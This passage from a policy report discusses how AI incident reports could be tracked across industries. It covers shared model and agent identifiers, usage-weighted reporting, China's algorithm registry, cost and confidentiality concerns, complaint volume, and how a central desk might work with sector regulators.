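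Reports from different industries are hard to link unless they name the AI system the same way. Security researchers solved a similar problem by giving each publicly known software flaw a shared number. AI reports would need at least two identifiers, one for the version of the underlying model and one for the agent built on it. If three reports of wrong dates involved the same model but different agents, investigators would look at the model first. If all three involved the same agent, its memory would be a more likely cause.

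Identifiers are more useful when investigators also know how much people use each system. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a desk receives 100 reports of wrong dates in a year, and that one agent accounts for 10% of all use. It should appear in about 10 of the reports. If it appeared in 30, chance would be extremely unlikely to explain the excess, but the reason might be that the agent's users handle more foreign documents than most.

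China's algorithm registry is the closest existing model for a shared record, but its entries identify products without recording their failures. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to give users a way to report problems. Companies must also tell the government about illegal content, but that duty would not cover an error such as a misread date. If all incident reports had to cite the product's registry entry, officials could connect reports about the same product.

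Identifiers have practical problems too. Lenders would have to ask on their forms whether the applicant had used an agent. A product may also switch between models from several companies during one task. Its maker would need to record which model handled each step, and might want to keep its suppliers secret. The desk could keep that information confidential and publish only the product's name.

### Cost, confidentiality and lost expertise

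Businesses have reason to worry about cost if each regulator adds its own AI form. Replacing several forms with one could save money, but adding a new desk while keeping the old duties would increase the burden. Public spending could also be substantial. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the June draft that FRONTIER grew out of would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI centre, though that sum would also have paid for supervising audits.

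DIGITALEUROPE objects to letting officials see source code, which it says creates security risks and adds little to existing documents and audits. The objection is partly convincing when it comes to detecting failures, since an investigator could find the misread date from the agent's memory and activity logs alone. But the association also wants the law to recognise that customers can refuse to let a provider collect their logs. Customers may have secrets to protect, but without the logs the provider couldn't notice the failure or explain it afterwards.

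A desk could also receive too many trivial complaints to review. If an agent had 100 million users and one in 10,000 complained each year, the desk would receive 10,000 complaints a year about that product alone. Companies could send monthly totals for familiar errors and full reports only for serious or unexplained ones. Staff would need to audit a sample of the totals, because a company might report a new kind of failure as a familiar error.

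The most serious objection to a central body is that it could weaken the regulators who know each industry. DIGITALEUROPE wants sector supervisors to lead wherever they already have the tools and access they need. A desk that forwards reports leaves those regulators in charge, but it could still hire away their best technical staff. Commenters told NTIA there were already too few people qualified to evaluate AI systems. If the central body instead lent its engineers to sector regulators for months at a time, the engineers could learn which errors are normal in a pharmacy or a bank, and would return better at spotting abnormal ones.
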